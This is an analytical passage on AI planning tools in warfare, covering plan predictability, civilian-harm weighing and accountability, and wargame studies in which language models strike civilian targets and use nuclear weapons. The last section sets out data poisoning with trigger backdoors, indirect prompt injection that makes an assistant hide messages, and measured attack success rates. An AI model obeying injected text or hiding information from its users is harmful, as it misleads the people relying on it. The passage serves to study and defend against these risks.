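Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture and think it harms defence as well as attack. Actors who rely on the same model lose the variety of viewpoints that would let one of them recognise a deception or something new. They offer no measurements, but a small calculation shows why their argument deserves attention. Suppose three headquarters each have a 20% chance of being fooled by an enemy feint. If their mistakes are independent, the feint fools all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on one model and share its blind spot, it fools them all 20% of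 the time.

Buying different models for different staffs should recover some of this independence, but the gain is limited. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models trained in similar ways may be less diverse than it seems.

Military planning already lacked variety before AI. Officers learn from the same manuals, attend the same colleges and use the same list of forms of manoeuvre, and an enemy can read much of the doctrine too. AI could therefore reduce variety less in a headquarters than it does among novelists or inventors, but none of the studies above tests this by comparing staffs that know the doctrine with the same staffs using a tool trained on it.

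### What an enemy gains by predicting the plan

An enemy who wants to predict the brigade's attack could describe the bridge to his own model and ask what an American brigade would do. The similarity between different developers' models makes this more likely to work. But he doesn't know what the brigade's staff typed into its tool, such as the number of working boats or the commander's guidance, and a different input may produce a different plan. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, adds that predictions based on past behaviour cannot anticipate when an opponent will act unconventionally. He is warning American and allied planners about their own predictions, but the same limit applies to an enemy trying to predict what they will do.

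A simple game shows how accurate the enemy's prediction has to be. Suppose the brigade can attack by a northern or a southern route, and the enemy has enough troops to guard only one. The brigade's chances of success are as follows.

| Brigade's route | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| South | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A tool that ranks plans by their average score gives the north (0.4 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.65, and the south (0.7 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.45, so it always recommends the north. Once the enemy works this out, he always guards the north, and the brigade's chance of success falls to 0.40.

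Now suppose the brigade tosses a coin to decide whether to attack in the north or the south. If the enemy guards the north, half the attacks go north and succeed with probability 0.4, while the other half go south and succeed with probability 0.7, for an average of 0.55. If the enemy guards the south, the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is also 0.55. Even an enemy who knows that the brigade is choosing by coin toss cannot push its chance of success below 0.55.

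No other mixture guarantees as much. If the brigade goes north with probability p, its chance of success is 0.7 − 0.3p when the enemy guards the north and 0.2 + 0.7p when the enemy guards the south. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Changing p in either direction lowers one of them, and an enemy who knows the mixture will guard the route that gives the brigade the lower chance.

Predictability does no harm, however, if nobody exploits it. When the enemy guards the north with probability r, a brigade that always goes north succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.5r, which is better than tossing a coin as long as r is below 0.7. Against an enemy who guesses at random, the route the tool favours succeeds 65% of the time, ten percentage points more than a coin toss. With these numbers, the premise about anticipation therefore requires an enemy who guards the right route more than 70% of the time, so a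 rough idea of the brigade's habits is not enough.

The game also weakens the argument that software must make plans predictable. A program can calculate the best mixture of options and choose from it at random, whereas people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns. Predictability then depends on how developers build the tool and how staffs use it. A tool that recommends the option with the highest average score will be predictable whether or not it uses AI, and so will an officer who uses a decision matrix to choose the same way.

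The randomness already present in a language model can't replace this. A model that recommended the north 80% of the time would give the staff some variety, but an enemy who guarded the north would hold the brigade to 0.46. The proportions have to be calculated from the game, and ordinary sampling takes them from the model's tendencies instead.

Using the random choice is harder than programming it. Half the time, the software would recommend attacking by the route with the lower score. Commanders who overruled it each time would always attack north, and their success rate would fall back to 0.40 against an enemy who expected that. Those who followed it and lost would have to explain to a superior why they had chosen the worse crossing at random. Randomising also works only among the options on the list, so it cannot select an upstream crossing that neither the tool nor the staff has proposed.

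### The value of surprise and the limits of counting

In the game, an unguarded route raises the chance of success by 0.5, but that figure is invented. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, cites two attempts to model combat that include surprise as a factor. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, listed it with morale, leadership and fatigue. The analyst Joshua Epstein listed it in 1985 with training, logistics and the use of terrain, and pointed to battles such as Austerlitz, where the side that looked weaker on paper won. These lists support the premise that surprise matters, but they don't show how much.

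Strength matters too. Gallitelli notes that a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 supports the use of force ratios in estimating outcomes, and that Clausewitz called superior numbers the most common element in victory. Achieving surprise often means attacking with less strength. For example, boats can land infantry where the enemy doesn't expect them, but the tanks have to wait for the bridge. An obvious attack with three times the enemy's strength may be better than a clever one with equal strength.

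AI might also help a force achieve surprise through speed, even if the enemy has correctly predicted its route. If a brigade can plan in an hour what used to take a day, it may reach a bridge before the enemy has mined it.

Gallitelli's main concern is that planning tools will overvalue what they can count. He draws on three principles from Clausewitz: numbers leave out courage and the will to fight, each side reacts to the other in ways that nobody can calculate in advance, and information in war is often wrong. He cites as a warning Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, who had brought quantitative management methods from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon. In Vietnam, captured ground was a poor guide to who was winning, so the count of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count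 would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. According to a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders considered the measure effective.

Gallitelli sees the same fault in COA-GPT, which its designers judged by points and losses. A plan that kills the most enemies could score well even if it missed a chance to go round them, turned the population against the force or lost a unit whose destruction would break morale. The simulation also assumes the planner knows where every unit is. He fears what he calls tactical overfitting, in which a tool produces plans that are perfect for the simulated world but fail in the real one.

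His comparison is a fair warning, but it is too harsh as a description of the experiment. The COA-GPT experiment used the scores only to compare methods. The language model was not trained on them, so it could not have learned from them to prefer killing to manoeuvre. The danger arises if a headquarters later ranks real plans by the same scores, or if developers train a tool to raise them. Officers in Vietnam made this mistake without AI, but software produces many more precise figures, which are easier to defend in a briefing than a colonel's sense that the enemy is about to give up.

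Gallitelli wants a successor to COA-GPT to express uncertainty by attaching probabilities and ranges to its plans. This would help with missing information about where the enemy is, but less with the enemy's will to fight, because a tool can't calculate a sound probability for something nobody has found a way to observe.

A scoring system can discard a new idea even after someone has thought of it. Planners know the boats and hours needed for the upstream crossing, but its main benefit, that the enemy will be watching the wrong place, has no obvious numerical value. If the staff leaves that benefit blank in its decision matrix, it has in effect scored it as zero.

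### Ideas that a staff would have missed

Although AI can remove ideas from a set of plans, one trial with military planners suggests it can also add them. In the academic year 2024–25, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model tool during four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that the students used it most in mission analysis, an early step in which a team is still widening its view of the problem. Psychologists call this divergent thinking, and call the later sorting and narrowing of ideas convergent thinking. Fewer students used the tool in later steps, but those who did reported better answers, perhaps because only the more persistent users were left.

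The students also used the tool more outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its output redundant. Small teams also tended to ask one another before they thought of asking the tool.

These findings come from surveys and usage records, and nobody measured whether the plans got better or more varied. They are also limited evidence of creativity, because an idea that is new to an artilleryman can be familiar to every logistics officer, including the enemy's. A tool that fills such gaps in a planner's knowledge makes a plan more complete and gives a small staff more options, but it may not make the plan harder to predict.

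Machines have surprised experts in other settings. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake, and went on to win the game. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, so it could discover moves that human players had neglected. A language model that imitates text cannot discover ideas this way unless developers connect it to something that tests them.

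War has no equivalent of the Go board. Gallitelli recalls Tolstoy's point that a chess player sees every piece and knows the rules, while a commander deals with chance, confusion and fear. A planning tool could practise in a simulator millions of times and find an approach no officer had considered. It might also exploit an error in the simulator, such as a marsh the programmers forgot to make impassable. Both results would look like original plans, so someone who knows the ground would have to tell them apart.

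An easier way to get unusual ideas is to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to work out what most models would say and then do something different. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which would be 3 if three ideas were equally common, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. More answers were also impossible to classify. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar limit. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models as a group stayed within the same range of ideas, which leaned heavily towards digital technology.

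For the brigade, such a prompt might be enough to make the tool recommend the boats instead of the road. That would help somewhat in the two-route game, where the aim is to avoid choosing the favourite route too often. The prompt is less likely to produce a crossing that nobody has tried before.

How much a force gains or loses also depends on whom the tool replaces. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that studies disagree about whether people or models score higher on tests of divergent thinking, but that in several a small group of highly creative people consistently outscored the models. For a force worried about weak officers, as China's appears to be, a competent, typical plan is better than a poor one, even if the enemy might guess it. An army with a few gifted planners has more to lose if the tool writes the first draft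 and they only check it.

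## Moral and legal judgement in planning

Sometimes the brigade should not carry out a plan even though it is workable and would surprise the enemy. Suppose one course of action at the bridge begins with an artillery bombardment of the town at the far end, where some of the defenders are positioned among the residents. The town is within range, the brigade has the shells, and the enemy doesn't expect a bombardment. Whether the brigade should go ahead depends on how important the bridge is, how many residents would die, and how many more soldiers the brigade would lose without the bombardment.

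### Moral choices before the first shot

Commanders and staffs settle most of these questions before anyone uses a weapon, which leaves the gunner who receives the coordinates with a much narrower decision. The division decides that the bridge is worth fighting for when it writes its order. If tanks could also cross at a ford ten kilometres away, choosing the ford might keep the fighting out of the town. Each course of action the brigade's staff develops also divides the danger differently. A night assault without artillery puts more of it on the brigade's infantry, while the bombardment puts more on the residents.

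Armed forces sometimes express acceptable harm to civilians as a number. The US military estimates how many civilians a strike will kill, a figure it calls the non-combatant casualty value, and sends strikes above a set threshold to higher authority. The threshold was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly 35 in Afghanistan in 2008, according to a study of leaked documents and testimony cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). The threshold only determines who must approve a strike, so a strike below it can still be unlawful.

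A planning tool can make a choice of this kind without anyone noticing. Suppose the staff expects 5 soldiers and 30 residents to die if it chooses the bombardment, and 20 soldiers and 4 residents to die if it chooses a boat crossing. A tool multiplies the residents' deaths by a weight, w, adds the soldiers' deaths, and recommends the course with the lower total. The totals are 5 + 30w for the bombardment and 20 + 4w for the crossing, so the tool recommends the bombardment only if w is below about 0.58, which in effect counts a resident's life as worth less than about 58% of a soldier's.

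If the staff's decision matrix has no line for civilian deaths, they have a weight of zero, and a plan to bombard a town can rank first however many people live there. An officer can at least see an explicit weight and object to it, but when a language model recommends the bombardment in a well-written paragraph, the officer has no number to dispute.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

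International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, limits the choices military planners can make. Its main rules on attacks appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its core principles.

Distinction means that a force may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property as such. An object becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. The bridge probably qualifies, because the defenders supply their positions across it. The town's school would qualify only if the enemy started using it for military purposes. Drinkall points out that the law has no "dual-use" category, a term officers often apply to bridges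 that civilians also need, so the bridge must be classed either as a military objective or as a civilian object.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula defines "excessive", and the rule compares unlike things, such as thirty lives and a river crossing. It applies to what the planners expected, so an attack may be unlawful even if it killed nobody, or lawful despite many deaths that the planners could not have foreseen. The weight w compares residents with soldiers, whereas the law compares civilian harm with military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how far saving one's own troops counts as a military advantage.

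Precautions are the feasible steps planners must take to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. At the bridge, they could include checking who is in each building, attacking when the road is empty, or using a weapon with a smaller blast. The protocol places this duty on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", so it applies to the staff as well as the commander. A staff that accepts a tool's target list without checking a recent image will struggle to show that it took every feasible precaution, which was the fault United Nations investigators found in the Minab strike.

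### Whether a model can weigh lives

One argument holds that a model should never do this weighing, however good its output looks. A person must answer for deciding that thirty deaths are acceptable, whether to a court, to the families or to their own conscience. Nobody can try or punish a model, and Drinkall quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who says that international humanitarian law is addressed only to human beings. If a staff simply adopts the model's balance between the town and the bridge, the plan contains a decision about life and death that no person has made. Critics of autonomous weapons make a related argument about dignity, that a machine reduces people to quantities in a calculation.

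Defenders of planning tools can reply that this confuses how good a judgement is with whether someone can be blamed for it. Software might estimate the deaths in the town more accurately than an exhausted major, and the residents would be safer with the better estimate. The argument about dignity also applies to what officers already do, since comparing 29 expected deaths with a threshold of 30 treats people as quantities too.

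The reply works for the casualty estimate but not for the decision based on it. Investigators can later compare the estimate with the number of dead, but nothing measurable shows whether the deaths were excessive. The best available assurance is that a person has considered that question and will defend the decision. The argument is therefore a reason to have the commander decide whether the bridge is worth the expected deaths, but not to keep software out of casualty estimates.

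A second reply is that human judgement is a poor standard to compare AI against. Much civilian harm begins with misidentification, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter, and software that checks targets against recent images might prevent some of these errors. This is a strong argument for using AI to check targets, but a weaker one for using it to propose more of them. Even when a tool correctly identifies a town as full of civilians, someone still has to judge whether shelling it would be proportionate.

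### Who answers for a machine's proposal

Human approval is meant to keep responsibility with people, but the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004 gives reason to doubt that it does. People bear full responsibility only for what they could understand and control. The commander cannot trace how a model arrived at its plan, the developers could not have known about this particular town, and the model cannot take the blame. Some of the responsibility for the residents' deaths may then fall on nobody.

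People may also deliberately blame an algorithm to distance themselves from a suspect act, which the philosopher Alan Rubel calls agency laundering. A commander who already wanted to bombard a town could ask an AI planning tool for options until it proposed a bombardment, and then say he had followed its advice.

Commanders have long approved plans written by staffs whose thinking they could not fully inspect, and armies still hold them responsible for those plans. The legal duty to take precautions also applies to plans produced by software. Under this rule, using AI leaves no gap in responsibility, because a commander who approves a plan without understanding it is at fault for doing so.

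The objection is correct that the commander should be held responsible, but this may not prevent the harm. A commander who doubts a captain's casualty estimate can ask how the captain reached it, and the captain risks their career by making something up. A model may give a false explanation of its estimate and faces no such risk, so the commander can be sure of the estimate only if somebody redoes the work.

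Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that decision-makers may come to carry out an AI adviser's proposals with so little thought that the adviser is effectively in charge. To prevent this, Drinkall proposes a condition he calls meaningful human deliberation, which requires that users have enough time, know the system's limits and can compare its proposals critically. A commander who has had an evening to consider three courses of action, with a legal adviser at hand, can fairly answer for the choice. If the commander had only two minutes to consider ten, he or she is still legally responsible, but much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process.

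### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that technology can cause moral deskilling, and Toni Erskine and Steven Miller have raised related concerns about using AI in decisions to go to war. On this view, people learn moral judgement by exercising it. A captain who proposes to bombard a town has to defend the plan to the legal adviser and the commander, and may remember the conversation for years. If a tool supplies the courses of action with the civilian harm already rated "acceptable", the captain has fewer such conversations. As a colonel, he will approve other people's plans with less judgement than his predecessors had.

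The loss of moral judgement may be harder to notice than other kinds of skill loss. A staff that gets worse at estimating fuel finds out when vehicles run out, but a staff that has become careless about civilian deaths may see nothing wrong with its plans, because it would need the judgement it has lost to see the problem.

The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. The studies of skill loss measured tasks such as finding disease during an endoscopy, and moral judgement may not fade in the same way. Officers also develop moral judgement outside planning, for instance by leading and disciplining soldiers. In peacetime they rarely decide anything about real civilians, so most of their practice comes from exercises. AI could make those exercises better. The executive officer at Fort Polk who had AI write difficult questions about artillery could as easily have asked for questions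 about the residents of a town.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites John Emery's research on American war games of the 1950s, in which replacing human players with computer models made the play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. Emery explains this by arguing that players feel empathy when a game makes them feel the weight of a decision, and that abstraction takes this away. This is a hypothesis, and the computers of the 1950s had little in common with language models. If he is right, though, the way a tool presents harm matters. A screen that reads "civilian harm: moderate" would give officers less moral practice than a map that shows the school, the clinic and the number of people asleep nearby.

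### Civilian targets in simulated wars

How much moral and legal review people must do depends on what the models propose. Drinkall tested three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated air wars. In each war, a single model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to bombing. The list included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use targets such as a bridge.

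Drinkall measures unlawful targeting by the civilian target rate, the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation. Llama averaged 3.47, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, and only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Llama chose at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. The region where Drinkall set the war made little difference, which supports his point that a force choosing a model also chooses a level of legal risk.

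Six countries each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices. A program that picked actions at random would hit civilian targets 42 times on average, twelve times as often as Llama did. The models therefore avoided hospitals and refugee camps most of the time. But the law prohibits every deliberate attack on civilians, so even one such strike in a real war would be a grave violation.

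Drinkall measured tolerated casualties by giving each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the past ten years. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The strikes that Llama chose on these targets averaged 28.4 expected deaths, compared with 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

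A few additional strikes on civilian targets late in a war could account for most of that rise, so it does not mean that the models accepted more deaths in every strike. For example, ten strikes on bridges have an average value of 5, but replacing one bridge with a hospital raises the average to 25.5. The values are also crude, because they ignore the time of day, any warning given and how many people live nearby.

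Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. No people played the same simulation, so nobody knows how often officers would have chosen these targets. Each model chose about 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation, with no significant difference between the models. This may be the more useful result for a planning staff, because a legal adviser would presumably stop a plan to bomb a hospital, but a plan to destroy a bridge looks ordinary and somebody has to ask who else depends on it.

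### Escalation in simulated crises

Drinkall adapted his simulation from one that Rivera and colleagues had used to study escalation. In the earlier simulation, eight invented countries interacted for 14 simulated days, and in each run one of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, controlled all the countries. One of the five was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario began without a conflict. The countries built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. All five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

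Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose their actions at the same time, from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

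At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those for use on or near a battlefield) in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and in two of those the accident rule had replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

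In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne warns that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. Each match had a winner, the models read in some scenarios that their opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable. A model that treated the crisis as a contest to win was therefore roughly following the set-up.

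Models look much more restrained when researchers ask them for advice. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 escalation scenarios and asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state should do. The options were no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model. The study comes from CSIS and Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in how such models appear because it sells the planning assistant Donovan.

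GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the contrast. The results differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, which makes about 32 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³²). That is about half of 95%, and the rest probably reflects the pressure of playing to win against an opponent.

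The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

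A model's restraint in one area also did not reliably predict its restraint in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in these crises, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. An army therefore could not use a model's score on nuclear questions to infer how the model would treat a town beside a bridge.

### How human players compare

Among these studies of models, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues includes human players. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

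The models and the human teams chose many actions at similar rates. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the teams on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Not all the differences made the models more aggressive. In the first move, all three were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive than people. This fits their mixed results better than Payne's claim that the study showed models were significantly more aggressive.

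The human teams often escalated too. Of those that began with de-escalatory actions, 65% turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73% of GPT-4's simulated teams and 86% of GPT-4o's. With only 48 human teams, the difference between them and GPT-4's teams could easily be due to chance.

One test added the president's priorities to the briefing: protecting American service members first, limiting damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation third. This made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not become more likely to fire, but they chose some of the options for holding fire less often. A commander's guidance that ranks the troops' safety first could similarly push a tool towards bombarding the town, even if the commander never intended the guidance to decide whether to bombard.

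The models were worst at simulating disagreement. Their simulated experts made short statements and almost always agreed, even when told to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. A staff that asked one of these models to play both a ruthless enemy commander and a cautious one might have seen little difference between the two. All three models are old, and nobody has published the same comparison for the models in Payne's games, so it is unknown whether officers in those games would have used nuclear weapons less often.

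### From playing a leader to advising a staff

In most of these simulations, a model's choice took effect immediately. In a headquarters, a planner, a legal adviser and a commander would review it, and any of them could reject it. The rates at which models bombed hospitals or launched nuclear weapons therefore do not predict what an army using them would do. The simulated decisions were also mostly ones that national leaders make. No model had to decide whether a brigade should shell a town to save fifteen of its soldiers, which is closer to what planners face.

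The sensitivity to wording and circumstances is more likely to carry over, because a staff also has to describe its problem to the tool. Officers who test a tool with calm questions may learn little about the advice it will give when the prompt says that the division will fail unless the bridge falls by dawn. They would have good reason to write such a prompt, since it might be true. Shrivastava and colleagues also found unstable advice in models' free-text answers, so the problem is not confined to multiple-choice questions.

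An AI planning tool can also shape a moral decision by leaving out options, even if it recommends nothing extreme. If all three courses of action it offers include a bombardment, the commander will choose among bombardments, and the legal adviser may find each one lawful. Neither may think to ask whether troops could cross at a ford ten kilometres away instead. Simulations with a fixed list of actions cannot detect this fault, because the researchers, not the model, chose the options.

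## Attacks through the data and the model

A planning tool may leave the ford off its list of crossings by accident, but an enemy could also try to cause the omission. Attacks on military computers usually require access, gained for example through a stolen password or a flaw in a server. But a planning tool bases its advice on material from outside the headquarters, so an enemy who can influence that material may be able to change the advice without breaking into anything.

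A false entry could also mislead older planning software, but language models are vulnerable in two further ways. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. They also receive both instructions and documents as text, so a document can affect a model through any instructions it contains as well as through its claims.

### Three entry points at the bridge

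Suppose the defenders want the brigade to attack down the road, which they have mined, rather than cross upstream by boat. They could try to influence the training data of the brigade's model, the information it retrieves, or the sensor reports.

Data poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from or looks up, so that its output is wrong in a way the attacker wants. Years before a war, an enemy might publish documents that end up in a model's training data. Such documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A model with a backdoor might compare river crossings sensibly unless the input names one particular river. For models that sort things into categories, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) separates targeted attacks, which change one particular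 label, from untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong label. Making software mistake one type of missile launcher for a lorry would be a targeted attack.

An attacker needs less patience to corrupt the documents a model looks up. Many tools fetch relevant documents and base their answers on them. If a local website falsely reports that the current upstream is too fast for boats, the tool may repeat the claim.

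In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material that a model reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The website could include a line telling the model to leave the upstream crossing out of its summary, instead of a false claim about the current. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user. The attacker only needs to control some outside content.

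The enemy can also deceive the sensors without altering the text. He might park dummy tanks beside the upstream landing site and transmit radio traffic that imitates a battalion headquarters. The brigade's software would work as designed and report that the upstream bank was strongly held. War on the Rocks warns that decoy formations and spoofed signals let an adversary exploit a staff's trust in its tools without tampering with the software.

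Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, describes a related technique called evasion, which exploits imperfections in how a model recognises things. Her example is drone imagery altered to disguise a mobile missile launcher. Unlike a dummy tank, which has to look like a tank to everyone, this kind of alteration might fool the software while a person looking at the same picture would still see the launcher.

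### Telling an attack from an error

The tools at Fort Polk got travel times wrong by up to an hour, but nobody intended the errors. An error is an attack only if someone intended it, and staff cannot tell that from what they see on the screen. They can compare the tool's output with its sources, but what they learn depends on what caused the error.

| Cause | What has gone wrong | Output compared with its sources |
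|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model error | The model has misread or invented something | They disagree |
| Poisoned training data | The model has learned a harmful response | They disagree, perhaps only when a trigger is present |
| Poisoned reference material | A source is false | They agree |
| Prompt injection | A source contains an instruction to the model | They disagree, and one source contains text that does not belong there |
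| Decoys or false signals | The sensors have reported accurately on something fake | They agree |

Rereading the sources therefore helps against some attacks and gives false reassurance about others, as the official database would have done at Minab.

Deliberate errors also fall in different places from accidental ones. A model's ordinary mistakes may concern a ration convoy or a phase line, but the enemy will introduce errors about the crossing he most wants to protect. Even then, an investigator might struggle to prove an attack. If a tool never mentions the boats, the cause could be a hidden instruction or the usual tendency of such models to give typical answers.

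### The poisoning study of October 2025

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Large models therefore looked safe, because few attackers could plant enough documents unnoticed. One earlier experiment had used 0.1%, which in a training set of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) comes to 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

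Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more data, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each version three times.

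The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. At the standard amount of training data, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

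The same pattern held for another behaviour, switching from English to German, when the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. It also held in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

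The fine-tuning result may be more relevant to armed forces, because few of them train large models from scratch but many want to adapt one to their own doctrine and vocabulary. A large collection of clean manuals might not offset a small number of poisoned examples. An enemy could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply this training data, though researchers have studied the practicality of such an attack much less than that of poisoning web pages.

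These were laboratory experiments with simple behaviours. Gibberish output could disable a tool at a bad moment, but a staff would notice it at once. To persuade the brigade to take the mined road, an attacker would need the model to make a plausible recommendation that was wrong only on this river, and nobody knows whether teaching a model something so specific takes more documents. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Earlier research on that question is inconclusive, and in the language-switching experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

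The study contradicts the belief that a huge training set protects a model by diluting poisoned documents. Defenders still have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to those documents. Ordinary testing may miss a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

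Researchers and companies have attacked finished models with prompt injection far more often, with success rates from almost nothing to more than 90%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 civilian scenarios, which included using office tools, writing code and operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the model do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final reply.

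In one scenario that resembles staff work, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A spoofed marketing message gets the assistant to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks ordinary to the user. At the bridge, the missing message could be a scout's report that the road is mined.

Of 271,588 attempted attacks, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate, so they were not running out of attacks that worked.

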